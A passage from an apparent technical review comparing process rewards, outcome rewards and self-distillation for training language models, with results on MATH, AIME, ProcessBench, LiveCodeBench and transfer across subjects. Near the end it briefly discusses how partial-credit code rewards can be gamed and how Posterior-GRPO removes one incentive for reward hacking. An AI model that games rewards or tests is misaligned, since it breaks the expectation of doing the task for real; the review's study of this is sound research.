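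Setlur and colleagues also looked at problems that the fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The policy trained with progress rewards solved substantially more of them than the one trained on outcomes. A PAV can also help without reinforcement learning. A search that used it to choose which partial solutions to continue was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to pick among finished solutions.

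All the language-model tests used problems from MATH, the same collection as the training problems. The problems that needed more than 256 attempts were hard for the model, but they were not chosen to require a different decomposition. The results therefore show that progress rewards can help a policy solve a wider range of problems within a familiar collection, but transfer beyond that collection was not tested.

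### What progress adds up to

To see where the effect of progress rewards comes from, suppose an attempt has four steps and ends in the right answer. The prover's success rate is 0.4 at the start, then 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 after the first three steps. After the last step it is 1, because the attempt already contains the right answer. If that answer were wrong, it would be 0.

| Step | Own progress | Progress from this step to the end | The same sum if the last step is wrong |
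|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |

The intermediate success rates cancel in each sum. What remains is the final outcome, 1 or 0, minus the prover's success rate just before the step:

A^μ(s_h, a_h) + A^μ(s_{h+1}, a_{h+1}) + … + A^μ(s_T, a_T) = R − V^μ(s_h),

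where R is the outcome reward and T is the last step. The policy had no influence on V^μ(s_h) when it chose step h, so this term is only a baseline. It can make training less noisy, but on average it does not favour any step over another. A trainer who credits each step with all the progress that follows is therefore doing outcome training with the prover's success rate as the baseline. In the version of GRPO with one total per attempt, progress rewards would cancel out like any potential-based bonus, because normalising also removes the extra factor of 1 + α on the outcome reward.

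PAV training avoids this cancellation by crediting each step only for its own progress. The training objective takes as fixed the partial solutions that the previous version of the policy reached, so a step gets no credit for later progress that it makes possible. With α = 5, the value Setlur and colleagues used for the smaller model, the second step in the table gets 1 + 5 × (−0.2) = 0, so training doesn't reinforce this setback even though the attempt succeeded. If the attempt had failed, the first step would still have got 0 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

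### What happens to the shaping guarantee

Progress rewards satisfy the shaping theorem when they are summed to the end of an attempt. The sum is a potential-based bonus, with the prover's success rate as the potential, plus a second copy of the outcome reward, and neither changes which policies are best. This guarantee holds only for the whole sum, so crediting each step only with its own progress gives sharper feedback but loses the guarantee.

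The loss can matter if the prover is good at one method only. Suppose a prover solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 in 90% of attempts that begin by factoring and 20% of those that begin with the formula, and it tries each half the time. Its success rate at the start is 0.55, so factoring earns 0.35 for progress and the formula earns −0.35. Suppose also that the policy succeeds 80% of the time after starting to factor and 90% of the time after starting with the formula. With α = 3, the value for the larger Gemma model, the credits are

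- factoring: 0.8 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.85
- the formula: 0.9 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.15.

Training now favours factoring, although the policy does better with the formula. Full crediting would have favoured the formula, because only the 0.8 and the 0.9 would have counted. The trainer never wrote a list of steps, but the prover's abilities had much the same effect as one. The resulting policy may fail on x² − 5x + 5 = 0, where the original would have succeeded.

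Setlur and colleagues recognise that the progress term by itself resembles methods for imitating another policy, and they include Q^π so that the policy can do more than imitate. The policies soon outperformed their provers, but this doesn't rule out a pull towards the provers' methods, because a policy could use the same methods as its prover and make fewer mistakes.

The choice of prover can limit the pull. A best-of-K prover built from the current policy can exaggerate the differences between possible next steps, but it ranks them in the same order as the policy's own success rates. This is because the prover's success rate, 1 − (1 − q)^K, always rises with the policy's success rate, q. In the reinforcement learning experiments, though, the provers were models fixed before training, so any pull was towards solutions that those models could already finish. To measure this pull, a researcher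 could train two copies of a policy with provers that are good at different methods, then compare the copies on problems that only one of those methods can solve.

### How much data outcome labels cost

If fully credited progress is just outcome training with a baseline, step signals may seem unnecessary. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) make a similar argument for learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each attempt has only a total reward, so they fit step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. They prove that this requires more data than using true step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, H.

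The result is surprising because, as with the implicit PRM, errors in the rewards for individual steps could cancel out when the rewards are added up. But if many recorded attempts reach the same state by different routes and continue from it in different ways, the errors before and after that state cannot cancel out in all of them.

The proof therefore needs good coverage, meaning that no policy under consideration takes an action in some state far more often than the recorded attempts did. Suppose a task has ten two-way choices and the recorded attempts chose at random. If the state doesn't include earlier choices, any policy takes a given action at most twice as often as the recorded attempts did. But if the state includes them, a policy that always makes the same ten choices takes its last action in that state 1,024 times as often, because on average only one in 1,024 recorded attempts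 makes all ten of those choices.

Language models are in the second situation, because their state contains all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions then essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder to achieve. Their theorem is more informative about tasks such as robot control, where different histories can lead to the same state. It also assumes that the true step reward is among the candidates the learner can fit.

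Jia and colleagues prove a second theorem, about progress rewards. Using any policy's advantage as the step reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward, whereas using success rates can lead to a worse one. This is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' finding that only some provers help, because the theorem concerns a learner that maximises the full sum of advantages, which is the telescoping case, and doesn't establish how fast that learner improves.

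In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) estimate how much more data a learner needs when each recorded attempt is labelled only with its total reward. With these outcome labels, the number of attempts needed grows with H⁴, where H is the number of steps. An earlier lower bound for step rewards grows with H³, so outcome labels multiply the number needed by at most a factor of H in the worst case. For a task with 100 steps, that could mean 100 times as many attempts. Their hardest example has two actions per step and no randomness in what follows, so the extra attempts are needed because many rewards are compressed into one number. The method they analyse needs the data to cover only the best policy, but it assumes that the learner's models can represent the step rewards and value estimates.

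Both analyses assume that the outcome is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie show that if an attempt succeeds only when every step is right, learning from outcomes alone can require exponentially more data than learning from step labels. With 20 two-way choices and one correct combination, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million. Almost every recorded attempt is then labeled a failure, whereas a learner with step labels could find the right choices almost immediately. A calculation that one mistake can ruin is closer to this case than to a sum, although many mathematics problems have several correct solutions and allow mistakes to be repaired.

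Neither paper studies transfer. Their guarantees apply to the task that produced the data, and the coverage condition excludes new tasks that require actions missing from the data. A learner could have enough data to find the best policy for equations with whole-number roots and still learn nothing about equations with other roots.

### Answers the base model almost never finds

A language model doesn't start reinforcement learning with random choices, so the amount of training it needs with outcome rewards depends in practice on what it can already do. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study this in a simplified model. Each problem has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, with k options for each token. Training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, which separate the correct next token from the wrong ones by a clear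 margin.

Outcome rewards can efficiently raise the probability of a correct response if the base model already produces one with reasonable probability. But a model that only guesses among k options for each of N tokens has a 1/k^N chance of being correct, so it almost never receives a reward. With ten options for each of ten tokens, it would need around 10 billion attempts to succeed once.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu rank a set of problems by the base model's chance of producing the correct response to each. To get the error rate below 5%, for example, the learner has to succeed on problems near the bottom 5% of this ranking. The lower the base model's chance on those problems, the more reward checks the learner needs. They prove that no learner restricted to outcome rewards can avoid this growth in the worst case, and call it the base-model barrier.

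If a process reward lets the learner check after every token whether the response is still correct, the learner can find the right tokens one at a time. The number of checks then grows with N × k, which is 100 in the example, instead of exponentially with k^N.

A simulation with 128 tokens and 32 options per token showed the same contrast. For four of the 32 types of problem, the base model's chance of giving the correct response was below one in a trillion. With outcome rewards, its chance on these four stayed at zero throughout training, while process rewards raised the average. A comparison of Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 MATH problems is weaker evidence. Both versions scored zero on the hardest problems, but with only 64 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero.

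The barrier is consistent with the results for recorded data, because Jia and colleagues assume that the data already cover good behaviour, while Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count the attempts needed to find it. The barrier may also explain why progress rewards helped on problems that 256 attempts had failed to solve. A prover that rarely solves a problem from the start may succeed more often from a good partial solution, and the policy can learn from the difference. But if the prover never succeeds from any partial solution, progress is zero for every step and the barrier remains.

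Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that each problem has only one correct response, so methods cannot conflict. A partial response counts as correct only if it matches that response so far. The reward therefore prescribes every token, and there is no second method for training to suppress. They also assume that step rewards are accurate and that test problems are of the same kind as the training problems. Their result is a good argument for step rewards when a model has to learn something new, but it leaves open whether the model could still use the new skill if problems were divided into different steps.

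### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

Outcome training can also produce some of the skills that step labels are meant to teach. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues trained language models to judge solutions. The model reasons in writing about a solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, then gives a verdict on the whole. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels never affect the reward, but a model that checks the steps carefully should get more verdicts right, so GRPO reinforces careful checking.

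Two older methods, the implicit PRM and *AutoPSV* (2024), also get step scores from outcome labels. *AutoPSV* trains a model to predict success and marks an error where the predicted chance of success drops, much as a progress reward would. The table compares all three methods on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution.

| Judge | Solutions with outcome labels | F1 |
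|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, rewarded for verdicts | 3,200 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted only | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, rewarded for verdicts | 3,200 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AutoPSV | 197,000 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, implicit PRM | 197,000 | 41.5 |

The best of these judges also beat the 78.3 scored by a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on step labels. The judge scored 80.0 on the OmniMath part of the test, which consists of hard competition problems, compared with 44.3 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. Training raised the Instruct model's score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving its labels and verdict, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't.

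Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are valid. In bits, it is at least

uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the validity of every step is known.

Suppose half the solutions are right and the model cannot tell which without reasoning, so the first term is 1 bit. If 5% of its verdicts are wrong, the second term is about 0.29 bits. If the steps almost determine the outcome and the third term is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.51 bits about the steps. If the third term is 0.8 bits, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

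The bound can be high even if the model can't locate a mistake. Reasoning that concludes only "this solution is wrong" already implies that at least one step is probably invalid, which may be enough to satisfy the bound. Something similar may have happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts improved quickly during training, but its ability to find the first mistake peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. A version of the model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both and stayed stable.

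Fan and colleagues therefore expect little benefit if the model can guess the outcome without checking steps, if training fails to improve its verdicts, or if it cannot already reason well step by step. They also expect less benefit when valid steps don't determine the outcome, as with agents that use tools. An agent can take only reasonable steps and still fail because it never ran a necessary search. On a benchmark of agent attempts, the share of first errors that the judges located rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, and one judge got worse on one of the four tasks.

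## Token-by-token self-distillation: gains in training, losses on new problems

Self-distillation scores every token a model writes, so its feedback is even denser than step rewards. In 2026, several groups compared it with outcome rewards by training copies of one model on the same problems and testing both copies on new ones. These comparisons come closer than any others to an experiment that isolates transfer failure. In several, self-distillation matched or beat outcome rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

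### How a model can teach itself

In ordinary distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In self-distillation the two are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a hint, such as a correct solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the usual procedure for mathematics. The student gets only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher gets the problem, the hint and the attempt. At each position in the attempt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, without writing anything itself. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

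Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, write the loss as

loss = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, c, y_<t) ),

where x is the problem, c is the hint and y_<t is the attempt up to position t. The first π is the student and the second is the teacher, whose probabilities the trainer holds fixed. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they disagree.

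Suppose the student has just written a root of an equation. For the next word, the student gives "Wait" a probability of 30% and "Therefore" 70%, while the teacher, which has the solution, gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence at this position is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.05) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.95), or about 0.32. Training reduces it by making "Wait" less likely.

Each token in effect gets a score of log(teacher's probability / student's probability), which is about −1.8 for "Wait" and +0.3 for "Therefore". An implicit PRM uses the same kind of ratio. According to Robert and Qader, this score measures how strongly the hint and the token are associated. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the score would equal how much the token changes the log-probability of the hint given the attempt so far. That would make it a change in potential, but the shaping theorem would not apply because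 the potential would not return to zero at the end. If the hint solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by factoring, tokens that begin a factoring attempt score above zero and tokens that begin a quadratic formula attempt score below zero, even if both attempts would succeed.

The two best-known versions differ in their hints. OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) uses a reference solution from the dataset. SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) uses one of the student's own correct attempts, or feedback such as an error message from a failed program.

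### How a solution changes the teacher's reasoning

Kim and colleagues first examined how hints change a model's reasoning. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then had the model answer these problems with different hints and counted how often it used ten words that usually express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe".

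| Hint | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its thinking passage | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote with the full solution as a hint | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model used fewer uncertainty words as the hint revealed more. The count fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. Much of that drop is due to shorter responses, but the rate also fell, from about 14 uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens to about 5.

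A model that can see the solution has little reason to express doubt as it reasons, but a student model without the solution may need to. To test whether this difference matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses written without a hint and, separately, on 800 written with access to the full solution. They evaluated the resulting models on tests including AIME24 and AIME25, the 2024 and 2025 editions of a math competition for strong school students.

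| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| Correct responses written without a hint | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| Correct responses written with the solution | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

So correct answers were not enough to make good training data. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length. The guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the others about 12,000, so the model may simply have learned to stop too early.

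### Comparable training scores, different results on new problems

Kim and colleagues then compared SDPO with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a large and varied set of mathematics problems. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME24 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC23. SDPO with the full solution as a hint reduced accuracy by about 40% on AIME24 and about 15% on AMC23, relative to the original model.

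This result alone is weak evidence about transfer, because SDPO also did worse than GRPO in training. Its score dropped sharply at the start and never caught up. When the hint left out the thinking passage, SDPO's training score came close to GRPO's, but its accuracy on the new problems still ended below the original model's.

The clearest comparison used Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and again left the thinking passage out of the hint. SDPO and GRPO reached comparable training scores. On AIME24, GRPO stayed roughly level, while SDPO got steadily worse as training continued. Better learning of the training problems therefore can't explain GRPO's advantage on the new ones.

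This run meets several conditions of the isolating experiment. Its training score is also more informative than usual, because the training set was so large that each problem appeared fewer than two times on average. But Kim and colleagues did not choose the AIME problems for requiring a different decomposition. The AIME problems are mostly harder than the training problems, so the result may reflect the change in difficulty more than a change in the kind of problem.

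AIME24 scores also call for caution because the test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Robert and Qader cite differences of up to 15 points between runs that differ only in their random seed. Kim and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging 16 attempts per question, and a steady decline is less likely to be due to chance than a single low score.

One AIME24 problem shows how the answers differ. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. The DeepSeek model trained with GRPO works out that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and those in the top row to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The model trained with SDPO derives both conditions but doesn't apply the second when counting, and answers 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checks its work only against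 the example grid in the problem, which doesn't expose the error because it is consistent with both the correct and the incorrect reasoning.

### Whether lost doubt is the cause

Kim and colleagues argue that self-distillation hurts performance on new problems because it makes the student model express less doubt. Models often write words such as "wait" just before reconsidering a mistake, so a student that stops writing them may also stop correcting itself.

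To test this, they ran ordinary GRPO but penalised the ten uncertainty words. They capped the advantage of each of these tokens at −0.5, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, as with SDPO but less steeply. Suppressing these words is evidently enough to cause some harm. A useful control would have penalised ten other common words, because penalising any common word discourages parts of correct solutions.

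Other measurements fit the explanation. The teacher and the student disagreed more than average on every uncertainty word, and almost seven times the average on one form of "Hmm". GPT-5.4 counted all expressions of uncertainty, including phrases outside the list of ten words, and found an average of 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

Expressing more uncertainty doesn't always help. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, GRPO also reduced the number of uncertainty words, and accuracy on AIME24 held up. Kim and colleagues infer that the model had been expressing more uncertainty than it needed. They also asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. This raised the teacher's count from 8.8 to 31.4 uncertainty words per response, but the student did only slightly better and still lost much of its accuracy on AIME24.

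The deeper problem may be that the teacher's advice depends on information the student will never have. One result is what *DAPD* (2026) calls "privilege illusion", in which the student asserts an answer without support and builds a derivation as if it already knew the answer was right. In *DOPD* (2026), which studies distillation more generally, giving a hint to only one of the two models brought small gains early in training, then worse performance and less varied output.

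*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from a teacher that would always succeed at the task itself. Suppose the task is to write ten identical binary digits, and the student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher's hint contains the student's whole attempt, and at every position the teacher recommends the attempt's last digit. If the teacher wrote its own answers this way, it would always succeed, because it would repeat the same digit ten times. But the last digit is random, so whatever the student has written so far, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often. Training changes nothing because, on average, these recommendations match what the student already does.

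### A reference solution is not a list of steps

These results are only indirect evidence on whether step rewards tie a skill to one way of dividing problems into steps. Self-distillation uses a separate solution for each problem, so it doesn't impose one division on the whole training set. The explanation Kim and colleagues propose also concerns checking, which is useful with any method. A self-distilled model might fail on x² − 5x + 5 = 0 because it factors the equation incorrectly and no longer checks the result, even though it could still use the quadratic formula.

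Self-distillation may also narrow the range of methods a model uses, which would be closer to the original worry. Robert and Qader cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B by Nicolicioiu and colleagues. Self-distillation raised accuracy on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Their explanation is that a hint drawn at random from the model's correct solutions usually shows its most common method, so rarer methods get little support.

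Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this risk more precise with a theorem in *Denser ≠ Better*. Among all policies with a given accuracy, the one closest to the original model produces correct solutions in the same relative proportions as that model. A self-distilled student that reaches the same accuracy by following its teacher is at least as far from the original model, and usually farther.

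Suppose a model solves an equation by factoring in 40% of attempts and by the formula in 20%, and fails in the other 40%.

| | Factoring | Formula | Wrong | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Smallest change that reaches 90% accuracy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.23 |
| Possible result with factoring solutions as hints | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.43 |

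Both trained policies are equally accurate on this equation, but the second has almost stopped using the formula. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tends towards the smallest change, but the theorem doesn't show that GRPO reaches it.

### The number and variety of training problems

Earlier studies had found that SDPO beat GRPO in chemistry, tool use and programming while producing shorter answers. Kim and colleagues suspected that those training sets were less varied than theirs. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the same types appear in training and testing. For programming, the original experiment trained and tested on the same 131 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and only some of the tests that check each program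 were new.

To test the effect of problem variety, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. GRPO's responses grew longer and tended to contain more uncertainty words as the number of problems increased.

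On AIME24 and the 500 MATH problems, GRPO did better the more training problems it had. SDPO did worst after training on the fewest problems, and even with the full training set it scored below the original model. More variety helped both methods on new problems, although it made SDPO look worse in training. A developer who tested only on the training problems would have preferred SDPO in the runs where it most hurt performance on new problems.

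This explains how the same method can help in chemistry and hurt in mathematics. If every test question belongs to one of six familiar types, a model can check its work much less and still answer correctly. The comparison across subjects is only suggestive, since chemistry and mathematics differ in many other ways, but the experiment with 1 to 512 problems is stronger evidence because it changed only the training set.

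### New programs and new subjects

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the main SDPO and OPSD experiments with stricter tests. They split the LiveCodeBench problems in half and trained on only one half. The table shows the share of problems solved after 80 training steps, roughly when the original study compared the methods.

| Model | Training problems: SDPO | Training problems: GRPO | New problems: SDPO | New problems: GRPO |
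|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 43.8% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 39.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |

With all three models, SDPO led GRPO on the training problems but trailed it on new ones. After 200 steps, GRPO had improved on new problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO had lost 0.5 to 9.9 points. By then, GRPO had also overtaken SDPO on the training problems with both Qwen models.

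The new problems came from the same benchmark, so SDPO failed on new examples of the task it had trained on. This is overfitting, a more basic failure than being unable to divide up a new kind of task. Most of SDPO's gain carried over to unseen tests of the same programs, which explains why the original experiment did not reveal the overfitting. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs per training problem than GRPO, as one would expect if it had memorised solutions.

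Another experiment by Adhinarta and colleagues comes even closer to isolating transfer failure. They trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on unseen questions from all five subjects, with four runs for each combination.

| Training subject | Accuracy on that subject: SDPO | Accuracy on that subject: GRPO | Average change on the other four: SDPO | Average change on the other four: GRPO |
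|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 points | +0.9 points |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 points | −2.1 points |

After training on biology, materials science or physics, SDPO and GRPO were about equally accurate on unseen questions from the training subject. On the other subjects, SDPO lost 7 to 13 points and GRPO lost none. After training on chemistry, SDPO was still more accurate than GRPO on unseen chemistry questions, so Kim and colleagues' chemistry result holds under the stricter test, but SDPO also had its largest losses on other subjects.

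The losses look more like forgetting than like a new skill that failed to transfer. After SDPO training on physics, for example, accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, with large differences between runs. Little of what the model learned with GRPO transferred either, with gains of only about one point on other subjects, but GRPO preserved what the model could already do. The science questions are also a poor test of whether a model can divide a task in a new way, because they are multiple-choice with four options and need little multi-step reasoning.

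Adhinarta and colleagues also found that OPSD's gains in mathematics depend little on the reference solution. In OPSD, the student's thinking mode is off and the teacher's is on. After this training, Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 33.1% on three competitions, up from 19.3%. The average was 33.2% when the teacher got the solution to a different problem and 44.6% when it got no solution. When the teacher's thinking mode was also off, accuracy hardly improved with any of these hints. The student had apparently learned to write in the style of thinking mode. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites other studies that found gains without solutions to the particular problems.

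Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first training update with that of the update GRPO would make on new programming problems. A small step in GRPO's direction on the new problems should raise accuracy on them. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), GRPO's update on the training problems scored +0.12 for Qwen3-8B, and SDPO's scored −0.17. The measure predicts only the effect of a very small step. In mathematics, OPSD's updates also scored below zero for every Qwen model, but OPSD with a thinking teacher still improved accuracy considerably.

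### A conflicting result in mathematics

Wang and colleagues had reported similar losses in July 2026, but one of their results seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. When Wang's team trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on DAPO-Math-17k, SDPO beat GRPO on competition mathematics by a wide margin.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 and AIME25 | 32.7% | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| 500 MATH problems | 73.9% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
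| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 62.9% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 81.6% | 80.8% | 74.5% |

The gain in mathematics may come partly from shorter answers. Wang and colleagues limited responses to 14,336 tokens in training, and the model's starting score on AIME is surprisingly low, given that Adhinarta and colleagues measured 76.4% on AIME24 for an earlier Qwen3 model of the same size in thinking mode. If a similar limit applied during testing, it would have cut off many long answers before they reached a result, and a method that shortens answers would help. SDPO training on science alone also raised the AIME score to 55.6%, which shorter answers explain more easily than new mathematical skill does. In runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Kim and colleagues found that SDPO gained quickly in training at first but still trailed GRPO on AIME24.

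The advantage also disappeared with models that don't write long chains of thought. After SDPO training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell from 50.0% to 35.8% on AIME and from 48.0% to 9.2% on the logic puzzles, whereas GRPO improved both scores.

Wang and colleagues found that SDPO did the most harm on tasks moderately similar to the training data. Performance improved on tasks very close to that data, and mostly held steady or improved on very different ones. They suggest that training changes how a model handles moderately similar tasks without teaching it anything useful for them. This pattern is based on about a dozen pairs of training and test sets, and four of the six clear losses were on one science test, GPQA.

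The differences became much larger when the model trained on several subjects in a row. After mathematics, science, tool use and programming, the GRPO model averaged 69.9% on ten tests, up from 61.6% before training. The SDPO model averaged 52.6%, and its score on one tool-use test fell to 9.9%. In another SDPO run, the trainer kept updating the teacher with the student's weights. That model scored almost zero on everything from the third subject onwards, because it endlessly repeated the formatting command that puts a box around a final answer. The student had learned this repetition from the earlier subjects, and the updated teacher reinforced it.

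The main comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both used a learning rate ten times as high for SDPO as for GRPO. A higher rate changes the model more and could itself cause forgetting. When Kim and colleagues tried SDPO with the lower rate, the decline was slower but ended in the same behaviour. They tested this on only one model, trained on mathematics, so the learning rate may still explain part of the losses in Wang and colleagues' sequence.

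### Repairs and how far they have been tested

Some researchers have tried less revealing hints. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a second model, acting as a critic, copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. This hint beat a reference solution by 5.3 points and GRPO by 16.1. Because the hint follows the student's own attempt, it can preserve a sound but unusual approach. Their review covers only mathematics, so these figures are not evidence of transfer to other subjects.

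Other repairs change which of the teacher's predictions the student copies. Entropy-Aware OPD, which Robert and Qader also describe, adapts the direction of the KL divergence to the teacher's confidence. The student learns to match the teacher's main choice when the teacher is confident about the next token, and an added term makes it keep all the teacher's plausible continuations when the teacher is uncertain. This should help preserve alternative methods, but the results in the review cover token variety, not performance on new kinds of task.

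*Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies an older form of self-distillation, in which a model writes new solutions with the reference answer in its prompt and then trains on them. At each position, the method considers the model's six most likely tokens given the reference, and picks the first that would have a probability above 20% without it. If none qualifies, it takes the most likely token, so that necessary but unfamiliar steps remain. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.2% on MATH, and from 61.4% to 63.2% on a set of short programming tasks, where ordinary self-distillation had lowered it to 53.2%. But each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, so these are gains on familiar kinds of problem. Unlike SDPO and OPSD, the method doesn't score the student's own attempts.

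*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) reports that limiting the teacher's influence at each token recovers little of the accuracy lost on out-of-distribution problems, because many small changes can still add up. Its method therefore also penalises the student for moving too far from a recent version of itself.

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler repair on tasks outside the training subject. After SDPO training on mathematics, they kept only the largest components of the change in each weight matrix and applied them at half strength. Accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 74.5% to 79.4%, compared with 81.6% before training, and GPQA accuracy rose from 58.7% to 61.6%. AIME accuracy fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, so the repair reversed most of the losses outside mathematics but also some of the gain in mathematics.

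## Code and tool-using agents

A computer can check many intermediate steps in programming and tool use by running them. Step rewards based on such checks are harder to fool than a PRM's scores. In the experiments below, these rewards reliably changed what agents did but didn't always make them more successful. Few of the tests required a different sequence of subgoals from the training tasks.

### Partial credit for a program

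A trainer can give a program partial credit for compiling, for passing some of its tests, or for the reasoning that led to it. All of these can mislead. A program that does nothing also compiles. If the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and six of the ten tests use non-primes, a program that always answers "no" passes 60% of the tests, while a nearly perfect program with a typo in its last line passes none.

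*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at finer feedback, scoring programs line by line. Dai and colleagues labelled partial programs by having a model complete them and testing the results, much as others had labelled steps in mathematics by checking completions against a known answer. They trained a PRM on these labels and used its scores as rewards. The pass rate of their in-house model rose from 28.2% to 29.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 31.8% to 35.8% on an internal benchmark. Both benchmarks contain ordinary programming problems, so the gains are not evidence that the model could break down an unfamiliar kind of task.

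*Posterior-GRPO* (2025) rewards the reasoning a model writes before its program. A trained judge scores the reasoning, but the score counts only if the program passes its tests. This removes one incentive for reward hacking, because fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong program gets no reward. The judge still scores the reasoning behind programs that pass, so training can still favour one correct method over another. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did 4.5% better on code generation than one trained with outcome rewards alone.

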